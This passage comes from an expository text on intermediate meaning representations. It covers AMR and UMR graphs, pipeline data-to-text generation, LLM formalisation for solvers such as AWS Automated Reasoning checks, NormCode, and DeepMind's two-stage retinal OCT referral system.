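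AMR also omits much of quantifier scope. "Every boy wants to read a book" can mean that there is one book they all want to read or that each boy has his own in mind. AMR attaches "every" to the boy and doesn't specify which reading is meant. That may be harmless when translating into a language with the same ambiguity, as with Esperanto in DLT, but not if a program has to draw conclusions from the graph.

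Idioms cause a different problem, because AMR's labels are mostly English words, not the concepts behind them. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, give the example "Her swan song disappointed her fans". Its graph contains a song with "swan" as a modifier, so it is almost identical to the graph for "Her bird song disappointed her fans" and quite unlike that for "Her final performance disappointed her fans", which is what the original sentence means.

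### Other languages and Uniform Meaning Representation

AMR's designers made it for English and did not present it as an interlingua. *Not an Interlingua, But Close*, a 2014 paper by Nianwen Xue and colleagues, examined how close it came by comparing graphs for English sentences with graphs for their Chinese and Czech translations. The English graphs matched the Chinese ones better than the Czech ones. This is a little surprising, since Czech is related to English and Chinese is not, and it suggests that relatedness is a poor guide to whether languages can share a representation.

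A common workaround is to keep the English labels. *HuAMR* (2025), which presents a parser for Hungarian, explains that cross-lingual work does this whatever the input language. This makes the graphs easy to compare, but the labels mark only the distinctions that English vocabulary makes. Hungarian, like Japanese, has separate words for an older and a younger brother, and the label "brother" loses this difference unless the annotator adds a modifier.

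Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR), which Jens Van Gysel and colleagues proposed in 2021, extends AMR to more languages and can record some of what AMR omits, including number, quantifier scope and aspect (such as whether an event is finished or still going on). A second graph records information across the whole document, including when events happened relative to one another and how certain the writer is of them. For "The boy wanted to go", this graph would place the wanting before the time of writing, so an auditor could see a tense error that an AMR graph would not show. UMR also lets annotators choose coarser or finer categories to suit the language.

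Annotators have to agree on every distinction the extra detail adds, and parsers have to learn it. Judging by the AMR scores, neither seems easy even without tense.

### Generating text in steps or all at once

Learned generators can take inputs other than AMR graphs. Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Neural data-to-text generation*, used database facts such as "Massimo Drago, club, Calcio Catania" to test whether a generator works better with readable intermediate steps. Their five-step pipeline ordered the facts, divided them into sentences, chose wording with numbered gaps for the names, filled the gaps with names or pronouns, and corrected the verbs and articles. They compared it with an end-to-end version that went straight from facts to text.

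They built each design twice, once with a GRU, an older network that reads its input one item at a time, and once with a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. The collection had 25,298 texts on 15 subjects, five of which appeared only in the test. In the table below, BLEU measures overlap with human-written texts on a scale of 0 to 100. The ratings come from 35 people, who judged on a scale of 1 to 7 how clearly the texts expressed the data. Two of the researchers checked 75 sets of facts for the last two rows.

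| | Pipeline, GRU | End-to-end, GRU | Pipeline, Transformer | End-to-end, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, familiar subjects | 55.8 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 50.8 |
| BLEU, new subjects | 38.6 | 6.3 | 38.9 | 5.9 |
| Rating for meaning, new subjects | 4.67 | 3.03 | 3.64 | 3.81 |
| Texts with all the input facts | 67% | 47% | 68% | 39% |
| Texts with added facts | 1% | 41% | 8% | 53% |

The pipeline's clearest advantage is that it invented much less. Given four facts about Ace Wilder, a Swedish singer and songwriter, the GRU pipeline wrote "Ace Wilder, born in Sweden, performs as Songwriter." The end-to-end Transformer wrote about a test pilot who was born in Dallas.

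The BLEU scores on new subjects are weaker evidence for the pipeline than they appear. Human raters strongly preferred the pipeline with the GRU, but with the Transformer they rated the two designs about equally. A pipeline that made its choices at random scored 41.5, higher than any of the four systems in the table. All the pipelines could copy an unfamiliar name from the data, but the end-to-end systems had no such rule, so some of the gap probably comes from copying rather than from the division into steps.

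Because the steps were readable, Castro Ferreira and colleagues could also audit them separately. The learned ordering step matched a human ordering 56% of the time on familiar subjects but only about 10% on new ones, where a random order matched 35% of the time. With the GRU, 77% of the cases still had all their facts after the ordering step, 73% after the division into sentences, and 67% in the final text. Most of the omissions therefore happened at the first step, before the system had chosen any words, which the end-to-end outputs could not have shown.

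A rule-based system followed the data most closely, with 91% of its texts including all the facts and none adding any. However, its developers had known all 15 subjects in advance.

These networks learned only from the task's own examples. A year later, Mihir Kale and Abhinav Rastogi reported in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* (2020) that T5, a model already trained on a large amount of general text, beat the pipelines when used end-to-end and did much better on unfamiliar subjects. The pipelines had lost their advantage in quality, but the end-to-end model still had no ordering step to check.

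### Giving graphs to language models

Jin and colleagues tested whether a meaning graph still helps language models trained on enormous amounts of text. They gave models an automatically parsed AMR alongside the original text on five tasks, most of which had reportedly benefited from AMR in earlier systems.

With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the graph lowered the score on four of the five tasks, by between 0.5 points (recognising logical fallacies) and 3.9 points (extracting events from biomedical text). The score for writing database queries rose by 0.6 points. Effects on individual outputs were larger than these averages and went in both directions. In translation, the graph improved 16% of the outputs and made 21% worse. Jin and colleagues tried to predict which inputs would benefit from a graph, with little success. AMR handles idioms badly, and on two sets of paraphrases involving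 slang the losses grew to 6.6 and 8.8 points.

There is only weak evidence for an obvious explanation, poor parsing. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify names in 131 sentences that had human-drawn graphs. The human graphs raised its score by 0.03 points and the parser's graphs by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample is small, and finding names may not depend much on the parts of a graph that parsers get wrong.

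A closer look at 50 paraphrase problems suggests that the trouble arises after parsing. GPT-4 identified the similarities and differences between two graphs with an F1 of 97%, but its final verdict on whether the sentences were paraphrases agreed with those findings only 80% of the time. Jin and colleagues conclude that better use of the graphs would probably help more than better parsers.

They also explain why a representation that helped older systems might not help a language model. In the older systems, researchers trained the second stage on AMR, so it could benefit from a simpler, more regular input. An off-the-shelf language model has learned mostly from ordinary text, and the best representation for it is whatever it already handles well. They acknowledge that training a model specifically on graphs would be a fairer test of AMR.

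The experiment is weaker evidence about AMR as an intermediate representation in the strict sense, because the prompt also included the original text, so GPT-4 could ignore the graph. When Jin and colleagues randomly deleted parts of the input, losing text did far more damage than losing parts of the graph.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors may use graphs better or need them even less. AMR is easier to justify when the next stage cannot take English as input. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), which deals with arguments that leave a premise unstated, uses AMR as a step between sentences and formulas in propositional logic, which a program can check. A formula built only from the graph would also lack what the graph omits, such as tense, so "the boy wanted to go" and "the boy wants to go" would count as the same premise.

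## Language models that write logic or code for a solver

A solver is a program that works out answers from formulas or code by fixed rules. It can't take ordinary English as input, so the English first needs formalisation, or translation into logic or code that a program can execute or check. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models for this step. The language model is the analysis stage, the formulas or code are the intermediate representation, and the solver is the generation stage. If the solver receives nothing else, the formulas or code are the sole channel between the two stages.

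Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models (PAL) in November 2022. The model reads a school maths problem and writes a short Python program, and Python does the arithmetic. With OpenAI's Codex, PAL solved 72% of a standard set of problems, compared with 66% when Codex did the arithmetic itself in prose. Two months later, Qing Lyu and colleagues published Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which extended the idea to planning and to questions about family relationships. It beat ordinary written reasoning on nine of ten benchmarks. In Logic-LM (May 2023), Liangming Pan and colleagues had the model write logical formulas for a theorem prover or a similar program. Logic-LM was 18% more accurate on average than written reasoning on five sets of logic problems. *Safe* (2025) lists Logic-LM and LINC, another 2023 system, as prominent examples of the approach.

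The solver can't make a reasoning mistake in such a system, but the language model can give it the wrong problem. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Divide and Translate* that language models had difficulty with the translation, the only part of the work left to them.

### From a written policy to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a version of this design called Automated Reasoning checks. Companies use it to check a chatbot's answers against a written policy, such as a staff handbook. AWS made it generally available in August 2025 (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). The chatbot writes an answer in its usual way, and the service returns a verdict on it, whereas Logic-LM produces the answer itself.

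Formalisation happens twice. When a company sets up the service, a language model divides the policy into passages and translates each one into variables and rules, which a program then merges. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example of a rule:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The notation puts each operator before the things it applies to, and `=>` means "if ... then". Under this rule, an employee who is full-time and has more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave. Each variable also has an English description, which the language models use to match the variable with people's words. If the description of `tenureMonths` doesn't explain how to convert years, the models may turn "2 years" into 2 instead of 24.

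The second formalisation happens whenever the chatbot answers a question. Say a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot says she is eligible. Several language models independently translate this exchange into premises (`isFullTime` is true, `tenureMonths` is 18) and a claim (`eligibleForParentalLeave` is true). A solver checks whether the translations are logically equivalent, and the share that agree becomes a confidence score.

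The solver then tests the claim by looking for values of the variables that satisfy the rules and the premises but make the claim false. None exist here, because 18 is more than 12 and the rule forces eligibility to be true. The claim therefore follows from the rules and premises, and the verdict is "valid".

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues first published the research behind the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). A later version, by An, Bayless and colleagues, defines seven verdicts. In the table, *M* stands for the policy's rules, *P* for the premises and *C* for the claim.

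| Verdict | When the service returns it |
|---|---|
| Valid | *M* and *P* together imply *C* |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* together imply that *C* is false |
| Satisfiable | *M* and *P* allow *C* to be true or false |
| Impossible | *P* contradicts *M*, or the rules contradict one another |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
| No translations | The text doesn't match any of the policy's variables |
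| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long to process |

A "valid" verdict covers only the parts of the exchange that the models translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. Untranslated text in effect bypasses the check, because an application that displays an approved answer displays all of it. The service lists the parts it couldn't translate, and AWS advises customers to treat them as a warning.

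An and colleagues illustrate the value of a solver with a park's price list. A pensioner with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot says she can't afford it. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, accepted this answer because the normal pensioner's ticket costs $35.75. The solver found that she could get in for $35.34 by paying partly with credits, which the park sells at a discount. Using credits reduces her pensioner's discount, but she saves slightly more on the credits than she loses.

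However, this result depends on how the formalisation treats the price list's statement that a 10% tax "applies to the final expense". The formalisation taxes the money the visitor spends. If the tax applies to the admission fee instead, paying with credits costs $35.94 and the chatbot was right. The solver explored the options more thoroughly than the language models did, but it could not determine which tax the park meant.

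### A correct proof of a wrong answer

AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives, as an example of clear writing, a policy that grants parental leave to full-time employees with "at least 12 months" of continuous service. The rule above requires more than 12 months, so the two differ only for employees who have completed exactly 12 months.

Take a full-time employee with exactly 12 months of service. The chatbot wrongly tells her that she isn't eligible. Under the rule above, the verdict would be "satisfiable", because the rule sets out when an employee is eligible but not when she isn't. A policy normally needs both, and AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* suggests adding this companion rule when a policy approves leave too freely:

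```
(=> (and isFullTime (<= tenureMonths 12))
    (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

The solver can now reach a definite verdict. The premises correctly state that she is full-time and that `tenureMonths` is 12. The companion rule makes her ineligible because 12 is less than or equal to 12, so no values of the variables can satisfy the rules and premises and also make her eligible. The chatbot's refusal is therefore "valid", and the service supplies the rule that proves it.

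If a chatbot correctly answered "yes, you are eligible", the solver would find the answer invalid. AWS advises applications to block such an answer or send it back to the language model with the rules it violated. If the answer were sent back, the model would probably replace it with a wrong one.

No error occurred after the policy was translated into logic. An auditor can confirm this by changing "more than 12" to "at least 12" in the first rule and "12 or less" to "less than 12" in the second. The solver then correctly finds the refusal invalid.

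Two examples in AWS's documentation mistranslate "12+ months", which includes exactly 12, as more than 12. In the troubleshooting guide, the mistake is in a rule meant to repair a policy whose source "requires 12+ months". In *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, it is in a rule labeled "GOOD", below a comment that grants leave at "12+ months". These are teaching examples, so they aren't evidence of how often the service makes this mistake, but they suggest that a person who knows the notation well can overlook it.

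Because the second stage is provably correct, the remaining risk lies mainly in the formalisation. AWS likewise tells customers that the translation step may contain errors, that the validation step is sound if the translation is right, and that a developer who gets an unexpected result should check the translation first. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) translates computer programs and developers' requirements into a language that a verifier can check. The paper acknowledges that its workflow is not end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally established that the translations are right.

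*Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues more strongly for this design. It holds that a language model may propose anything, provided that a sound program makes the final check. One of its examples is a system that proves competition theorems, with the proof language Lean certifying every step. Those theorems are already stated in Lean, so the system can't succeed by proving the wrong statement. In the parental leave case, however, a language model also writes the rules for the final check, so the check can guarantee that an answer follows from those rules, but not that the rules match the handbook.

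### What the 99% figure counts

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* adds that this applies to unambiguous translations, which is a large qualification. An and colleagues report a different figure, soundness of more than 99%, where

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

They started from the 59-document development set of ConditionalQA, a public collection of questions about policy documents. They made wrong answers by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. They tested each of the resulting 377 correct and 186 incorrect examples three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the rules that the language model extracted from the documents.

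| Method | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Soundness | Failures to formalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5 |
| AWS service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 1 |
| Language model as judge, three votes that must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | not applicable |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 696 |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 1,149 |

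An and colleagues report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approved, as well as soundness, because a checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. Recall was only 14.9%. They consider this acceptable for a bank or an airline, where approving a wrong answer does more harm than sending a correct one for revision or to a member of staff.

An and colleagues chose soundness because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. But a person who has just received an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong. Of the service's 179 approvals, 10 (5.6%) were wrong, compared with 7.6% of the language-model judges' approvals. By this measure the logic helps, but much less than a buyer would expect from "99%". The wrong answers were also artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that these may not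 resemble the mistakes chatbots really make.

A language model can recover some of the lost approvals by revising rejected answers using the solver's explanation. When An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. However, the service itself judged the revised answers, and repeated revision gives a wrong answer more chances to be approved. In a similar test on the benchmark, with up to ten rounds, soundness was only 89.9% when measured against the verdicts of a panel of language models. The panel also makes mistakes, so the true figure is uncertain.

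### How often formalisation goes wrong

Since the solver is sound, the ten wrong approvals must come from a bad formalisation of the policy or the answer, unless the benchmark's own label was wrong. Other formalisation errors don't appear in the table. A rule with "more than 12" gives the right verdict for every employee except those with exactly 12 months, so it would pass a benchmark that has no such employee. Tests that score only the final answer therefore tend to undercount formalisation errors. *LeanGuard* (2026) describes work on a verifier designed to catch incorrect translations that don't change the solver's verdict.

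LINC and Logic-LM failed more visibly. They could not formalise 41% and 68% of the cases, respectively. Logic-LM was built for logic puzzles, and An and colleagues adapted it for this test, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to it. As with the gaps in KANT's translations, a visible failure is less dangerous than a plausible but wrong formula.

Results can be much better when the text is clear. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates requirements into a logic for the order of events, which can express that an alarm must sound before a door opens. It got 96.4% of the formulas right on one strict test set and 100% on another. These scores apply to sentences with one clear reading, because the researchers removed 48.43% of the existing benchmark examples for ambiguity or inconsistency. For driving laws, the main obstacle was the vocabulary of basic statements used to build the formulas.

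Language models can also make formalisation errors that a human translator would be unlikely to make. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports a manual check of 108 steps in which a language model turned informal arguments about computer programs into logic. The model sometimes left out a limit that an earlier step had established. It could also write an increase in a variable as *x* = *x* + 1, which is a normal instruction in programming but false for every number in logic. In this system such errors waste time but do not make the final result unsound, because the program is already formal and a proposed result can be checked against it. This check is not available when the source is informal text, such as a staff handbook.

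### Checking the formalisation

Comparing independent translations removes some errors. When An and colleagues required three translations to agree, wrong approvals fell from 27 to 10. The comparison is stricter than matching words, because a solver can search for a case in which two formulas differ. Given "more than 12" and "at least 12", it would find the employee with exactly 12 months. But AWS applies this method to the chatbot's exchange, not to the policy. In the parental leave example, all three models would correctly record 12 months of service, so the wrong verdict would still have full confidence.

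*NeuroSTAR* compares several candidate formulas for the requirement itself, and uses differences in their meaning to guide the language models towards a common version. This could catch the 12-month slip if at least one candidate did not contain it. If all the candidates contained the same mistake, their agreement would only make the wrong formula look more reliable.

Translating the rules back into prose helps people who can't read logic. An and colleagues do this with fixed templates, so that a language model can't introduce a new error. A reviewer could then compare "greater than 12" in the translation with "at least 12" in the handbook. A more natural paraphrase might be less useful, because it could easily turn the rule into "12+ months", as the comment in AWS's best-practice guide does, and hide the difference.

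Reading the rules is also a lot of work. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. AWS generates a fidelity report, which links each rule to its source sentences and scores how well they match, and a quality report, which flags conflicting rules and unused variables. Reviewers can use these to decide where to look, but the conflict check would not flag the two parental leave rules, because they are consistent with each other even though both are wrong.

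An and colleagues tested human review on Ryanair's refund policy. One automatically extracted rule denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another granted them to passengers who were denied boarding. The rules contradicted each other for a passenger in both groups, and the reviewer found the missing exception by looking into the resulting "impossible" verdict. Other problems were in the policy itself. For example, it offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who still took the flight qualify, and only the airline can settle that.

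The review took several hours. Before it, the service approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. This is encouraging, but 18 wrong answers are too few to show that the service rarely approves wrong answers, and the researchers had held back only about a third of the tests from the review.

Other systems also rely on checking the rules once and then reusing them. *ATA* (2025) formalises each document once, and an expert can correct the result. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns instructions for AI agents into rules about what they may do. A program checks for invalid syntax and rules that have no effect, and a language model compares the rules with the instructions. "More than 12" would pass the program's check, so the language model would have to notice that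 it differs from the instructions.

Tests can find an error that reviewers overlook. In AWS's service, the solver can generate scenarios from the rules, and a person decides whether each one should be possible. An and colleagues point out that these scenarios start in logic, so any disagreement must come from the rules, not from the translation of a question. Reviewing them therefore audits the extracted policy separately from that translation. A scenario with exactly 12 months of service would expose the boundary error, but one with 18 months would not. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that help customers improve a policy using tests they have written, but these tools can't repair a boundary that the tests don't cover.

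Even when the formalisation is perfect, a statement that follows from true premises can lead people to believe something false, as Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. A chatbot might tell a new employee, "Once you have worked here for 24 months, you will be eligible for parental leave." This is true under the 12-month policy, so a solver would approve it, but the employee would reasonably conclude that she had to wait two years. Chan and colleagues propose using language models to catch such cases, because these models tend to draw the same inferences as human readers. This check would be fallible, as is the translation into logic before the solver runs.

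### NormCode and tasks that don't fit into logic

Many tasks can't be reduced to rules for a solver. No formula determines whether a summary of a contract is good. NormCode, the planning language that Guan and colleagues presented in December 2025, still separates the work that needs a language model from the work that doesn't. A simple step in a plan looks like this:

```
<- summary
    <= summarize the text
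    <- raw document
```

Read from the bottom up, the step takes the raw document, summarises it and produces the summary. Summarising needs a language model, but other steps only collect several results into a list, choose one of them, repeat an operation or skip it when a condition is false. A program carries these out by fixed rules, without a model and without examining the content. Each step has its own number, and the system stores every result. Because NormCode isolates the steps from one another, an auditor can see which steps used a language model and exactly what each step received.

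Guan and colleagues conclude that if a plan fails, the cause must be in a step that used a model, since the mechanical steps are deterministic. This is too strong, because the plan itself can be wrong. If it passes last year's handbook to the next step instead of this year's, the mechanical step will deliver the wrong handbook every time. Language models may help write the plan from a person's instructions, which Guan and colleagues describe as the most fragile part of their system. The compiler translates the finished plan back into prose for experts to review before it runs, but Guan and colleagues note that the compiler itself "validates structure, not intent".

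The evidence for NormCode so far consists of two demonstrations. In one, the system ran its own compiler as a plan of about 50 steps. In the other, a plan of about 25 steps added numbers of up to 150 digits in various bases without a mistake. The plan produced ordinary Python code to do this, so the perfect score shows that the system can pass data correctly through nested loops but is little evidence of how reliable steps are when they depend on a model's judgement. Guan and colleagues have not yet compared NormCode with simpler ways of prompting a model or measured whether it helps auditors find faults faster, but they list both as future work.

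## A retinal scan reader with a tissue map between two networks

Reading a medical scan is another task that nobody can fully write down as logical rules, but neural networks can learn it from examples. Developers usually train one network to go straight from the image to a diagnosis. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that divides the work between two networks, developed by Google's AI company DeepMind with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Both networks learned from examples, but people decided what the first would pass to the second.

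The input is an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, a three-dimensional image of the back of the eye. OCT is similar to ultrasound but uses near-infrared light. The first network gives every point in the scan one of 15 labels, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease such as fluid within the retina, and three kinds of image fault, such as the gap left by a blink. The second network takes this map of labels and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

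### Why a tissue map is a statement of meaning

Each label is a claim about one place in the eye, for example, that the retina contains fluid there. An ophthalmologist can check the claim against the scan. De Fauw and colleagues also define every label in writing, so two people who disagree about a label can consult its definition.

The tissue map has no grammar. It shows that fluid is under the retina by the fluid's position on the map, whereas an AMR graph needs a labelled link to show that the boy is the one who wants something. Like the graph, the map consists of discrete symbols. The second network receives only the label at each point, not the original scan's brightness or the first network's confidence, so information from the scan cannot bypass the map.

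Leakage is still possible. A full map has about 29 million labels, and even the coarser copy that the second network receives has 4.5 million. Patterns among these labels could carry information that no single label contains. For instance, the first network might often draw ragged edges around a certain kind of damage. The second network learned from the first network's maps rather than hand-drawn ones, so it could have come to depend on such patterns.

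### Training and accuracy

Ophthalmologists prepared 877 scans for the first network by segmenting them, which means marking the area that each kind of tissue occupies. They segmented only about three of the 128 slices in each scan. This took about as much work as segmenting 21 whole scans but covered a much wider range of eyes and diseases.

The second network needed many more examples than the first, but nobody had to draw the tissue maps by hand. De Fauw and colleagues generated them by running the first network on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, then paired the maps with diagnoses and referral decisions taken from medical records and expert review.

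They then tested the system on 997 other patients, using each patient's later records to determine the right referral. It made 55 errors, or 5.5%. Of eight Moorfields experts who saw the same scans, the best two had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six did significantly worse. When the experts could also see a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, five of them came close to the system's accuracy. The system never recommended observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

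De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network end-to-end, from scan to referral, on the same 14,884 cases, and its error rate was 5.5%, the same as the divided system's. The test could have missed a difference of about one percentage point, but dividing the system reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. This is a better result for an intermediate representation than GPT-4's results with AMR graphs.

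The result also weakens one of the paper's arguments for the design. De Fauw and colleagues write that end-to-end approaches typically require millions of labelled scans, but their own end-to-end network needed fewer than 15,000. For patients scanned on the original device, segmenting slices by hand added work with no measurable gain in accuracy.

### Five maps of the same eye

Parts of a scan are sometimes too unclear to show which tissue is present, but a single map would have to label them anyway. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained the first network five times, each time with different random starting values and a different order of examples. The five versions tend to agree where the image is clear and may differ where it isn't. A viewer can show their maps one after another as a video, which makes the doubtful areas easy to see.

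Five versions of the second network each process all five maps, and the system averages the 25 results. AWS's policy checker withholds a verdict when its translations disagree too much, whereas this system passes every map to the second network. An auditor who wants to explain a referral therefore has to look at all five maps.

As with AWS's translations, agreement among the maps doesn't prove them right, since all five versions learned from the same hand-segmented slices.

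### Repairing one network for a new scanner

The main test used scans from a Topcon device. De Fauw and colleagues next tried the system on 116 patients scanned with the Spectralis, a Heidelberg Engineering device that produces images with higher contrast. The error rate rose to 46.6%.

That figure alone does not show which network was at fault, but the tissue maps were visibly wrong. The first network had labelled the unfamiliar structures as extra layers of the retina, and its five versions disagreed strongly.

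The researchers segmented slices from 152 Spectralis scans and retrained the first network on these and the original 877 scans. They also gave it separate input layers for the two scanners. They did not change the second network or train it on new referral decisions. The repaired system made 4 errors in 116 patients. A smaller trial with a third scanner, the Zeiss Cirrus, also showed an improvement.

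| Scanner | Scans tested | Errors before retraining | Newly segmented scans | Errors after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectralis | 116 | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Cirrus | 61 | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

Errors on the Cirrus scans fell from ten to six, which could be due to chance. The Spectralis result is much more convincing. Ng's procedure requires perfect maps, but drawing them by hand would mean segmenting every slice of every patient's scan, so retraining the first network was a practical substitute. Since nearly all the errors disappeared while the second network stayed the same, they must have come from the maps.

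The repair is also some evidence against leakage. If the second network had depended heavily on quirks in the original first network's output, replacing the first network with one of a different design should have caused new errors.

The map has the same advantage as an interlingua, because a new scanner, like a new source language, needs a new analyser but no new generator. An end-to-end network would probably have needed Spectralis scans with known referral decisions. De Fauw and colleagues report no experiment with such a network, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

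A more direct stage audit would score the maps themselves. Some of the same researchers later did this for a segmentation network in *Validation and Clinical Applicability of Whole-Volume Automated Segmentation of Optical Coherence Tomography* (Wilson, Chopra and colleagues, 2021). Three retinal specialists ranked the network's maps against ones that expert graders had drawn, using scans from 173 patients. In 73% of the scans, the panel ranked the network's map as comparable to or better than at least one expert's. But maps with high numerical accuracy scores did not reliably rank higher. As with Smatch, the score may not reflect how much each error matters. A small patch of fluid may matter more to the patient than thousands of correctly labelled points of healthy tissue.

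### What the labels leave out

De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that one label per point may not be enough for other diagnoses. For example, the map can't show how inflamed a tissue is. It also gives all the healthy layers of the retina the same label, so it doesn't distinguish the nerve fibre layer, which is important in glaucoma. The second network can't recover this information, just as a generator can't recover the tense that AMR omits.

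They suggest giving each point several labels or adding continuous measurements. Other researchers have built separate networks for what the map leaves out. Arian, Behzadi Far and colleagues (2026), in *The Application of a Deep Learning Algorithm for the Segmentation of Retinal Nerve Fiber Layer*, trained one to mark only the nerve fibre layer in glaucoma and other diseases of the optic nerve.

A correct label can also mislead the person who sees it. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) asked 30 Moorfields optometrists to diagnose 30 cases each. The optometrists diagnosed ten cases without the system, ten after seeing its diagnosis, and ten after seeing both its diagnosis and its map. They agreed with the reference diagnosis 81%, 75% and 68% of the time, respectively, yet they trusted the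 system more when they could see the map. The researchers had deliberately chosen many cases in which the system's diagnosis was wrong or ambiguous, so these figures don't show how the system would affect ordinary work.

The maps could mislead optometrists even when the system's diagnosis was right. In one case, the system's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis were both "normal", but the map marked small areas of membrane on the surface of the retina, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. Carmichael and colleagues explain that the people who segmented the training scans had to mark any trace of membrane, whereas clinicians usually diagnose one only if it matters to the patient. The map and the diagnosis can therefore both be correct by their own standards, but someone who treats the map as a diagnosis will sometimes be wrong.

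### The system outside Moorfields

Several years after the 2018 paper, the system was still a research tool. *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2022) set out a plan to test it on patients at high-street optometry practices, as part of a British trial called HERMES. The trial recorded the system's recommendations but did not act on them.

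*Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants. It supported scanners from two of the makers that the practices used, and even then 30% of the images had an unsuitable size or format. The second network may not need to change for a new scanner, but somebody still has to adapt the first stage to each device and file format.

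Among those 204 participants, the system recommended a referral for 96% of the people who needed one, but also for 80% of those who did not. Few participants were in the second group, so the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 63% to 92%. Sharma and colleagues later judged the same recommendations by the system's own preset referral rules and found that every recommended referral was justified under those rules.

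This suggests that most of the unnecessary referrals came from the rules and not from misreading the scans. A companion paper, *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (2025), also gives differences between clinicians' judgement and fixed rules as the probable explanation. The clinicians took medical history and patients' preferences into account, but the system had only the scan. Better maps would not remove this difference. The system also made errors that the rules don't explain, since only 78% of its urgent referrals were right even by its own rules. These figures don't show which of the two networks was responsible.

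### Tissue maps in 2025 and 2026

Many newer retinal systems still produce a map, but often have no second network. Hogg, Talks and colleagues (2025) tested one for monitoring wet macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels can leak fluid into the retina. A segmentation system measured the fluid at two successive visits, and fixed thresholds determined whether the disease was active. The thresholds were an increase of 1 million cubic micrometres for fluid within the retina and 2 million for fluid beneath it.

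On 521 pairs of scans, 95% of the system's "stable" verdicts and 58% of its "active" verdicts were correct, both higher than the rates for the clinics' own decisions. Anyone can check a threshold against the measured volume, and changing the threshold doesn't require retraining a network. But the rule can't correct a wrong volume. Hogg and colleagues want trials with patients before clinics rely on the system.

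Patients with wet macular degeneration use Notal Vision's scanner at home. The device marks retinal fluid and estimates its volume, according to the FDA's *Notal Vision Home Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) System*, and a doctor decides what to do next. The company's study included 336 participants (Eyes On Eyecare, 2025). The algorithm agreed with expert graders as well as the graders agreed with one another, according to Ophthalmology Times's *Notal Vision publishes positive results from pivotal study of AI algorithm*. This comparison audits the map directly, which is appropriate because the map is the device's output.

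Other researchers have built models that read retinal images without a tissue map. The best-known example is RETFound, which Yukun Zhou and colleagues at Moorfields and University College London published in 2023. It first learned to fill in hidden parts of 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images. Developers can then train it on a smaller set of labelled images to recognise a particular disease. It represents each image as a vector, with no tissue labels or scores for named concepts.

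This avoids the limit of one label per point. Zhou and colleagues adapted RETFound to predict heart failure, for which an annotator would not know what to mark on the scan. But if such a model starts making errors on a new scanner, its developers have no map to inspect and would normally need scans with known diagnoses to retrain it.

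## Concept layers in image classifiers and language models

A concept bottleneck model is a compromise between RETFound, which turns a retinal image into an unlabeled vector, and De Fauw and colleagues' tissue map, which labels every point in the scan. Developers train one layer of an ordinary neural network so that each number in it stands for a concept people have named, such as "bone spur" or "black wing". The rest of the network predicts the answer from those numbers alone.

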